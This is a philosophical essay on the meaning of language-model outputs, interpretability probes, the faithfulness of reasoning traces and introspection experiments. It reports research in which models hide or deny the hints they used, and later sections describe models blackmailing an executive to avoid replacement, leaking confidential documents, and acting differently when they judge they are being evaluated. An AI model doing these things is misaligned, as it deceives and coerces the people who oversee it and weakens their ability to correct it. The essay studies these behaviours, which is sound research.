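Researchers can test a model far more thoroughly than a person because they can run the same weights on as many sums as they like. Suppose a model gets every short sum right and some very long ones wrong. It may be adding with occasional errors, or perfectly computing another function that matches addition on short sums. Even a full list of its answers would fit both descriptions. Kripke thought that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer meant it to do as well as on its physics. But nobody wrote a rule for addition into a language model, and Kripke's sceptic would also question what the designer meant.

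A device that computes quus in the obvious way has to compare its inputs with 57, so an engineer could look for that extra step. If the mechanism lacks it, quus will probably predict the next answer badly. But an eight-digit calculator can't add 1 to 99,999,999 correctly, and we still say it adds, because we go by what people use it for as well as by its mechanism.

The same puzzle arises for "closed". Suppose *quosed* means "shut" for valves numbered up to V-500 and "open" for the rest. If none of the plant's 300 valves is numbered above V-500, every correct report that a valve is closed is also a correct report that it is quosed. Then the company installs V-501, and the model outputs "V-501 is closed" while water is running through it. The report is false if "closed" has its ordinary meaning, but true if it means quosed. Nobody at the plant would accept the second reading as an excuse,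 but explaining why they would be right takes some work.

### Does anyone need exact meanings?

In his 1992 paper "Immaterial Aspects of Thought", James Ross used puzzles like Kripke's to argue that some thinking, such as adding, can't be wholly physical. He held that no physical process has determinate content, because whatever a machine does will fit incompatible functions such as plus and quus. But he thought that people really add, and don't just do something that matches addition only up to a point. On this view, a calculator only simulates addition, and a language model could only simulate the thought that a valve is closed.

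Ross argued that we can't coherently deny his claim about people, because to say that people only approximate addition, we must already have addition itself in mind. But we can deny it with words that are only as exact as our words ordinarily are. Kripke's sceptic also began with people, and it is hard to see how anything immaterial would answer him. If the thought of addition had some non-physical feature, he could ask why that feature meant plus and not quus.

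Dennett had already rejected the assumption that people's thoughts are so exact. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, proposed treating mental states as representations and giving up the intuition that their meaning is original. Dennett imagined a man called Jones who travels to a planet of "schmorses", which only a trained biologist can tell from horses. As with the vending machine in Panama, Dennett thought there need be no deeper fact about whether Jones, looking at one, wrongly believes that he sees a horse or rightly believes that he sees a schmorse. If so, Jones's thoughts are no more exact in this respect than a machine's states.

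This means accepting that there is sometimes no fact about what you yourself are thinking, which many people find impossible to believe. But Dennett also expected that two interpretations would rarely fit equally well. He made a tiny crossword with two complete solutions, which was hard because each letter has to fit words in both directions, and a person's life supplies many more clues than a crossword. Systematic swaps like Putnam's avoid this difficulty by reinterpreting all the words at once, so an interpreter still needs a reason to reject them.

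### Solving for Karl

Davidson and Lewis tried to say what makes one interpretation better than another when the interpreter starts from scratch, a task called radical interpretation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lewis's version, about a man called Karl: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest is what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson let the interpreter use only behaviour, while Lewis also allowed facts about the brain.

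The interpreter has to work out belief and meaning together. Suppose Karl looks at a shut valve and says "Zu". Perhaps "zu" means "closed" and he believes the valve is closed, or it means "open" and he wrongly believes the valve is open. The *principle of charity* favours the interpretation that makes his beliefs mostly true, so the interpreter should choose "closed".

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that charity applies first to obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and not to quantum computing. Lewis's version of charity also lets Karl be wrong, because it ascribes to him the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. Interpreters look for rationality too. If Karl wants to stay dry and thinks the valve is open, he shouldn't climb into the pipe.

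Charity alone doesn't exclude *quosed*, and even favours it, since it makes the report about V-501 true. Rationality does exclude it, because nobody who wanted to keep crews safe would have any use for a word that grouped shut valves with open ones. Lewis's preference for natural groupings excludes it as well.

The two versions of charity can lead to different interpretations of the model's reports in the simulator. Suppose a copy of the model has always worked there. If we choose the interpretation that makes most of its reports true, we should take them to be about the simulated valve. If we ask what errors we would have made in its place, we may take them to be false reports about a real valve, because a person who had only that text would also think she was reporting on a real plant.

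### One model, many parts

Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" is about interpreting one person, Karl. But one set of weights can produce "The valve is closed" for an operator and, a moment later, a play in which an engineer insists that the same valve is open. An interpreter who pools everything the model writes won't find a single believer whose beliefs are mostly true and consistent.

She could interpret each character separately. The assistant would then believe that the valve is closed and the engineer would believe that it is open, and neither would contradict itself. But some characters exist for only three lines, which gives her very little evidence of what they believe. She could instead try to interpret whatever produces the characters, but everything a model writes continues some text, so the model has no clear equivalent of an actor's time offstage.

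When a model's verdict on a question changes with the prompt, Chalmers suggests treating this as a case of what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". A man who says that flying is safe but grips the armrest at every bump, for example, neither clearly believes it nor clearly doesn't. For a model, we can often get a more definite answer by asking what it believes in one conversation.

### What a probe measures

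Researchers might find a single set of beliefs behind all the characters by looking inside the model. Chalmers calls for *propositional interpretability*, which means working out a system's attitudes to whole propositions. Finding the concepts isn't enough, because if "valve" and "closed" are both active, the model could be representing that the valve is closed, that it isn't, or that someone should close it. He proposes a "thought log", a running list of a system's judgements and goals. Researchers can draw evidence from what an internal state varies with (*information*) and what it does (*use*).

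A probe relies on information. Suppose a researcher wants to find a state that represents "closed".

1. She collects sentences about valves and sorts them into "closed" and "open".
2. She runs each sentence through the model and records the numbers, h, at one layer.
3. She fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for the "closed" sentences and negative for the others.
4. She tests the formula on sentences that she hasn't used before.

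If a researcher's formula can tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence describes a closed valve or an open one, she says that the model represents whether the valve is closed. That label comes from how she sorted the sentences. If all her closed valves were in cold places, the formula might be detecting cold.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were very good at telling true statements from false ones. Their data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing.

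This is a practical version of the plus and quus problem. Among the sentences that researchers can label with confidence, the true ones are mostly the same as those that are true and easy to check online, or those that scientists accept. Better test sentences can separate some of these properties, but researchers also want to use probes on questions nobody knows the answer to, and they can't test the probes there.

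Interventions provide evidence about use. In a 2022 experiment that Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could normally do both, so describing the change as "the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" overstates it.

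Sparse auto-encoders are networks that re-describe a model's activity using a few active units out of millions. The units are labelled afterwards. According to Chalmers, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet used Claude itself to interpret the units, and just under half seemed interpretable. One unit that researchers associated with the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to other bridges.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal state a belief.

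- *Accuracy*: it mostly marks true sentences as true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it treats "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and their negations the opposite way.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- *Use*: it guides what the model writes, as a belief would. If researchers push the state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model might recommend a newspaper in the rain.

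The accuracy and coherence conditions apply charity and rationality to the inside of the network. Herrmann and Levinstein think all four conditions come in degrees, and that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. They also cite evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the pattern separating true from false sentences about cities could change when the sentences were negative.

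Uniformity, the requirement that a model keep track of truth in the same way across subjects, partly reflects what researchers need. A model might do this differently for each subject, and researchers then couldn't use what they had found to learn what it believes about a new one. It would be strange to deny on these grounds that the model has beliefs, but fair to say that researchers haven't found a single state that records them.

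### Labels from the model's own vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, don't sort sentences to get their labels. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an internal state would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, now or later. They average this over a thousand prompts, to find what the state *generally* disposes the model to say. If h is the state and J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final layer, the lens computes

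softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the labels.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" part of the state for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

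Replacing the model's internal state for "France" with the one for "China" also made it answer with China's capital, language and continent. A state that works across all these questions is much more plausibly read as meaning "France" than one that affects only a single sentence. The swaps were unreliable, though. Of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 when the swap was applied at double strength.

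Another swap suggests that a model may not have a single view even within one conversation. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Beyond these responses, there may be no fact about which language the model as a whole took the passage to be in. People can be divided like this too. A brain-damaged patient known as D.F. could post a card through a slot although she couldn't report the slot's angle.

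The lens may also help with the problem of many parts. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character such as a cynic or a poet, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but not when it answered as Claude, or in the base model. Post-training may therefore give one character a special status, which an interpreter could use to decide which sentences to treat as sincere. But the lens is designed to find words that a model is disposed to produce, and a model may be disposed to add a disclaimer without judging that something is untrue. The lens also couldn't distinguish the waterworks from the simulator, because the computation is the same in both.

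Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens mainly covers concepts with single-token names, and that some of its lists make no sense to them. The lens also doesn't show how the words in a list combine. From a list containing "valve", "pump", "closed" and "not", we couldn't tell which of the two is closed, so the lens doesn't provide the propositions that Chalmers wants.

Besides, the lens labels a state with a word, and someone still has to interpret that word. *J-Space (2026)*, an article that applies the lens to a small open model, notes that words with several meanings make the labels ambiguous. If an engineer swapped "open" and "closed" in the model's token table, the lens's labels would swap too, although the network would be unchanged.

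### As definite as what people mean?

None of these methods answers Quine's argument. But his argument and Kripke's apply to people too, and we don't normally conclude that people's words have no definite meaning. We accept that a woman means addition by "plus" because she usually gives the same answers as everyone else and lets others correct her when she makes a mistake. Kripke took Wittgenstein's solution to be roughly that nothing inside her makes it true that she means addition, but other people can properly treat her as adding as long as she agrees with them closely enough.

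By that standard, "closed" in the waterworks report means shut, not quosed. The model's reports normally match the way the staff use the word, and the staff would treat "V-501 is closed" as a mistake. A frozen model may repeat the mistake tomorrow, which makes the model unreliable but doesn't make the report true.

It is harder to say what the model *believes*. Most people keep most of their opinions when they change jobs, and when someone's opinions vary with the people around her, we hesitate to say what she really thinks. A model's statements can vary much more with its instructions, and the evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein review doesn't identify one internal state that records its beliefs on every subject. So the report about V-501 can be definitely true or false even if there is no definite answer to whether the model believes it.

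## Do the words in a model's stated reasons mean what they seem to?

An operator who doubts the report about V-501 can ask the model for its reasons, or read the reasoning trace it wrote before answering. Suppose the trace contains "The flow meter reads zero, so the valve must be closed." She will probably take this as an account of how the model reached its answer.

That could be a mistake even though the English is plain. The model may have based its answer on a supervisor's note in the log saying that the valve was shut. The sentence would then have its ordinary meaning but give the wrong cause for the answer. A stranger possibility is that training has given the words a different function in the model's computation, so they no longer have their ordinary meaning.

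Evidence that a model misreports its reasons doesn't support the idea that its words don't have their ordinary English meanings, because anyone who calls a reasoning trace unfaithful on that evidence is already reading it as ordinary English.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards a particular answer by adding features such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features shifted the models' answers, but that the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

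Two years later, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to write long traces. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

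Young repeated the design with 12 models whose weights anyone can download, some of them only a few months old.

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the answer changes to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the trace acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

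In 10,276 cases where a hint influenced a model, 69.7% of the traces contained an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It depended little on model size but a good deal on the kind of hint.

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| It appears as the answer key in data attached to the question | 69.9% |
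| An automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates aren't directly comparable to Chen's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous, and the model may have been updated between the studies. Even within Young's study, another way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. The design also can't rule out that some answers changed to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case the model had nothing to acknowledge. The problem remains despite these limitations, but they are a reason not to quote any single number as the faithfulness of language models.

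A model can leave out a cause without stating a falsehood. If it writes four true sentences in favour of option C and omits the professor's hint, a reader is misled only because she expects the reasons to be complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That could happen if the hint led the model to look for an argument for C, and that argument then helped produce the answer. Outright denials are harder to excuse. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hints.

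Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this to suggest that models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that the user asked only for a letter from A to D, and post-training teaches models to write short answers.

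Models can misreport their reasons even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) checks whether a model argues for the same answer to two ordinary questions that should have opposite answers. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether valve A is older than valve B and when asked whether B is older than A, with a different argument each time, something other than the arguments is probably producing the "yes". Models trained to reason did better on these tests but still failed some.

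### Carrying the 1

All these experiments infer the cause of an answer from the model's behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the cause inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the network from "features", units that often respond to something recognisable, and traced how the features affected one another. They then tested the results by suppressing features in the original model.

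The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features that produced "95" in this conversation were the same ones as before, and they don't carry a 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right.

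The reply is false because "carried the 1" means what a schoolteacher would mean by it. Most people would take a past-tense answer to "how did you get that?" as an account of what happened, which weakens the defense that the reply is a justification written in the style of a report. That defense has some basis, because people who ask how you got 95 often want to know why 95 is correct, and the schoolbook method does show that.

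Sometimes the stated reason matches the mechanism. In another test, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her side, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and its stated reason was that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for preeclampsia were active in the model before it answered. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model's answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

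We can't tell from these cases how often stated reasons are right, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes.

The addition case is consistent with the view that meaning is use. In Harman's version of that view, for example, "carried" keeps its role in arithmetic even when a model, or a schoolchild who copied the answer, uses it in a false account of one calculation.

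### Thoughts that researchers put there

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, what they write about their inner workings may not depend on those workings at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it.

He recorded the model's activity on text involving some concept, such as bread, and subtracted its activity on neutral text. This gave a list of numbers, v, that stood for the concept. He then multiplied v by a strength α and added it to the model's state h at one layer, giving h + αv. The model had read that researchers might inject "thoughts" in this way, and it had to say whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

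Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best layer and strength. They mentioned an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so they couldn't have inferred the injection from their own words. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that the details they added, such as describing a thought as "overly intense", may be made up.

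In another experiment, he put the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activity from before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. So a statement such as "I meant to say that" can depend on an earlier internal state as well as on what looks plausible. (It can also be wrong, since in this case it was Lindsey who chose the word.)

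Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, with 821 concepts. Neither model claimed to detect anything in trials without an injection. When a concept was injected, the models often detected that something had happened but named the wrong concept. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that the Qwen model named, 3,542 were "apple". If the model had been slightly misreading the injected concept, its mistakes should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it detects an anomaly and then guesses, and that it guesses correctly because the injection is pushing it to talk about that concept anyway. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which also found signs of detection in several open models, accepts that naming the right concept doesn't prove that a model has recognised it.

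Even the detection result needs some caution, because at one setting the Qwen model also answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered "yes" more often to the real question, so an injection doesn't simply make it agree to everything, but a general tendency to agree seems to be part of the effect.

Lederman and Mahowald compare their result with a 1977 claim by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people explain their own behaviour partly by making up causes afterwards. We don't conclude from this that people mean nothing by "because".

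Post-training can make a model's claim to detect an injected thought depend on whether there is one, which bears on what the claim means. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma3-27B before and after post-training. The base model claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, and no more often in trials with one. After post-training, it made no false claims and detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind the model's refusals, which may also make it deny having thoughts, detection rose to 63.8% and false claims to 7.3%. A second model gained the ability when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it to imitate good answers.

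So the sentence "I detect an injected thought" went from having no connection with injections to having a fairly reliable one. It seems better to say that its meaning stayed the same and it became stronger evidence, since we would naturally call the base model's claims *false*.

### When only the answer counts

Everything so far fits the view that models write ordinary English and are often wrong about themselves. But the way developers train reasoning models gives some reason to doubt that this view also holds for their reasoning traces.

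In much of this training, the model writes a trace and an answer, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is correct, the developers adjust the weights to make the whole sequence more likely, including the trace. The program doesn't check whether the trace makes sense. If putting the word "however" in odd places leads to more correct answers, training will tend to make the model do it more often.

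This weakens one reason for thinking that models inherit the meanings of words. Koch argued that developers build a model to apply words as its training texts do, but training on answers alone isn't designed to do that. On the proper-function account, too, a word in the trace that survives this training may have the function of leading to correct answers, whatever it once meant.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a model's written reasoning to the notes of someone who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in abbreviations that only they could follow, and leave out most of their calculations. A visitor who read the board as an explanation of the person's thinking could easily misunderstand it.

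A model is in a similar position, because anything it uses to produce the next token must be in the text so far or recomputed from it.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each one from those before it. For example, after 1, 1, 2 comes (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 5. But a program could also add 10 to each number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would subtract 10 from each number before using it in a calculation, and from the final 52 to answer 42. Someone who read "12" as twelve would misunderstand the working, even though the answer was right.

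We could discover this code by changing a numeral in the trace. If we change the 12 to 13, a program that uses the code will treat the numbers as 1, 1, 3. It will get (1 × 3) + (1 × 1) + (3 × 1) = 7 and write 17. A program that read the numerals as ordinary numbers would get (11 × 13) + (11 × 11) + (13 × 11) = 407. So an experiment can narrow down what the numerals do, even though we can't learn this by reading the trace.

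Levy and colleagues show only that a model could use words in a private way. They also mention a reason to expect it to use them in the ordinary way, which is probably easier than inventing a code because a model first learns from an enormous amount of ordinary text.

### Directions for the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested how much the content of a trace matters, using traces that a program can check. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising squares first. In these traces, "create" followed by numbers records that the search has found a square, and "close" records that it has finished with one.

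Some models trained on mazes and solutions alone, and others on examples that also included the correct trace. A third group trained on mazes and solutions that were each paired with the trace for a different maze. Each model trained on 500,000 examples.

| Training examples | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | none written |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
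| Traces for other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Models that wrote directions for the wrong maze and then solved the right one did slightly better than models that had learned from correct traces. The difference was much larger when models were trained and tested on more cave-like mazes, at 89.1% against 56.2%.

In the models trained on mismatched traces, "create" can't mean what it means in A*, since the squares it lists have nothing to do with the problem. It may have acquired another role, as the shifted numerals did, or it may only fill space. Levy and colleagues note that each extra token gives a model a little more computing capacity regardless of what the token is, so a trace could help much as humming helps some people concentrate. On a theory of meaning as use, the word would have a new meaning in the first case and none in the second. We can't tell from the scores alone which is correct.

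The experiment is also artificial, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the traces. In a more realistic test, they took models that had learned from correct traces and trained them further by rewarding only the answer. For the cave-like mazes, the share solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the other mazes, validity stayed at about 97% or 98%. So rewarding only the answer can make traces worse, but it doesn't always. This standard also counts a whole trace as invalid if one step is wrong, but a person who makes one slip in a long calculation is still using numerals in the usual way.

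In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), some of the same researchers argue against reading traces as thoughts, including the "aha moment" that DeepSeek-R1's developers admired in its traces. They are right that "aha" doesn't prove a sudden insight. But their maze models are an imperfect comparison, because they never learned English, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was trained on text by millions of people who wrote "aha" when they noticed something. The comparison is closer for an existing language model that Valmeekam and colleagues retrained on the mazes, with largely similar results.

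### "Disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage"

Commercial models also show signs of unusual word use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways that were hard to interpret as English. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose found that several models' traces included passages that readers couldn't follow, although the final answers were clear.

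An odd word may still have a definite use. Suppose "overshadow" appeared whenever a model was about to drop one option in favour of another, and deleting it made the model keep both. We could then learn what the word means, as we learn the slang of a trade. If it appeared with no discernible pattern and deleting it made no difference, it would be better to treat it as a meaningless by-product of training. Training that rewards whole sequences will sometimes reinforce a useless word because it happened to appear alongside useful ones.

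Judged by public use, however, a model that writes "overshadow" to mean "drop" is misusing an English word. This is the same standard that made "V-501 is closed" an error. But it applies much less to a trace that nobody reads, where the only user of the word is the model itself at a later step. If the waterworks starts showing traces to its operators as explanations, "the flow meter reads zero" will have to be judged by how the operators use those words.

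### Traces that do the work

The content of a trace must matter for some tasks, although the maze results might suggest otherwise. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, but if it writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there. Levy and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that, at least for certain constructions, this lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

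Experiments that alter the trace support the same conclusion for some tasks. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, put mistakes into it and reworded it. According to Young, the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiments with hints that a model could use only by working something out. The models almost always showed in the trace that they had used the hint. That makes sense, because a model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, but it can't do a long calculation that way.

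When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, it had already answered 95, so those words could not have affected the answer. Suppose instead that a model adds 36 and 59 in its trace and writes "carry the 1" before adding the tens. If we change the 1 to a 2 and the model then answers 105, the phrase has the same function in the model's working as in a schoolchild's.

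## Can stated reasons be read without knowing the environment?

Suppose the engineers at the waterworks let the model close the valve as well as report on it. A gauge sends rising pressure readings, and the model sends a command to close the valve. When the operator asks why, it writes, "I closed it because the pressure was rising." The simulator sends the same readings to a copy of the model, which sends the same command and gives the same reason. At the waterworks, the pressure in a real pipe was rising and a real valve closed, but neither happened in the simulator.

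Suppose also that the stated reason is faithful, meaning that the rising readings did lead to the command. It is then faithful in both places, because the computation is the same. Someone who examined only the model would find nothing wrong with its explanation in either place, but still wouldn't know whether there had been any pressure.

How much this matters depends on why someone is reading the explanation. The operator wants to know what happened in the pipe, so she needs to know which valve the sentence is about and whether it is true. Both depend on whether the model is connected to the plant or to the simulator. An engineer may instead want to predict what the model will do the next time the pressure rises. She can do that without knowing which one it is connected to, as long as the simulator sends exactly the text that the plant would send.

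### The model's reason and the facts

Philosophers distinguish the reason for which someone acts, as she sees it, from a reason there actually is to act, and often call these *motivating* and *normative* reasons. If an office worker hears a fire alarm and runs downstairs, her motivating reason is that the building is on fire. If the alarm is faulty and there is no fire, her behaviour still makes sense, and we would say she left because she *thought* the building was on fire.

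The same distinction applies to the valve case, whether or not the model literally thinks anything. We can treat the model's motivating reason as whatever consideration led to the command, as described in the model's words.

| Situation | The model's stated reason | Was real pressure rising? | Did a real valve close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, working gauge | rising pressure | yes | yes |
| Plant, gauge wrongly shows a rise | rising pressure | no | yes |
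| Simulator | rising pressure | no | no |
| Plant, gauge stuck on a low reading | none, since it leaves the valve open | yes | no |

In the first three situations, the model did send the command because the *readings* were rising. An investigator can establish that from the model's records, but she has to check the gauge to know what, if anything, needs repair. If the gauge was faulty, the model responded sensibly to bad information and the engineers should replace the gauge. If the gauge was working and the model still closed the valve at the wrong moment, they should examine the model.

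### "A real deployment"

The simulator is useful for prediction because the model can't distinguish it from the plant. Most tests are easier to recognise, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one.

In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes experiments on 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that could read and send email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that day. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the replacement. When Alex also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

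In a further experiment, Anthropic used the prompt to tell the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before acting. In 21.4% of 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation was real, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those runs. In 64.8% of the 500, it wrote that it was in an evaluation, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. In the rest, it didn't commit to either answer.

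The company was fictional, so the roughly 107 statements that the situation was real were all false. They were still informative, because blackmail was more than eight times as common in the runs that contained them.

This result is a correlation, because Anthropic didn't choose which runs would contain which statement. The prompt was the same in all 500 runs, so the differences between them presumably came from random sampling. Writing "this is real" may have made blackmail more likely. Or the model may have begun some runs by dwelling on the replacement, which then made both the statement and the blackmail more likely. Anthropic adds that it can't be sure what the result means, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

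A researcher could investigate further by writing one statement or the other into the model's trace and letting the model continue. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of being evaluated than when they are not. Anthropic's alignment researchers later suggested asking two questions about a worrying test transcript: could a similar situation arise in real use, and does the model behave in the test as it would outside it?

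### Changing the situation

Anthropic also varied the scenario itself, which helps check the models' stated reasons. If a model's stated reason for blackmailing someone is to avoid being replaced, and that reason is true, the model should be less likely to blackmail when nobody plans to replace it.

When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. In the matching experiments on leaking documents, the only leak in a hundred runs came from Llama 4 Maverick. So something about the threat, the conflict or the two together produced the behaviour.

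Anthropic also kept the threat but removed the conflict by telling the model that its replacement would have the same goals. The effect varied widely between models.

| Model | Blackmail with threat and conflict | Blackmail with threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 67% | 6% |

In one trace, GPT-4.5 justified acting at once by citing the "explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence". The threat alone rarely led GPT-4.5 to blackmail anyone, so a wish to survive can be at most part of the explanation, though someone who read only that trace would naturally conclude that it was trying to survive. The same stated reason would have been a better guide to why Claude Opus 4 acted.

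In other experiments, Anthropic kept the conflict but guaranteed that nobody would replace or restrict the model. It then gave the model a chance to leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared the model's goal. Every model tested did so at least some of the time, so self-preservation can't have been the reason in those cases.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark that measures it in the most advanced models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models distinguished evaluations from ordinary conversations much better than chance.

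Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object in *Lessons from a Chimp* that this shows only that models can classify transcripts. They compare the models to a program that can tell photographs of indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Nobody would say that such a program knows whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

They are right that the experiment doesn't show that models know when they themselves are being tested. But the comparison with the program is a little unfair, because the program doesn't receive a photograph of the room it is in, whereas a model in a test does receive the text of that test. The model has the clues it needs, but it still has to be shown that it uses them when it acts.

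Anthropic's notice comes closer to showing this, because the model had to judge its own situation. However, the notice also prompted the model to consider whether the situation was real, which it might not have done otherwise. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a situation is real unless someone asks, since the blackmail rate was high only in the runs where Claude Opus 4 called the situation real. But even in those runs the rate was 55.1%, well below the 86% and 96% without the notice, so being asked whether it was in a test may itself have reduced blackmail.

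### Chimps and "scheming"

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that research on AI "scheming" in general repeats the mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers don't want.

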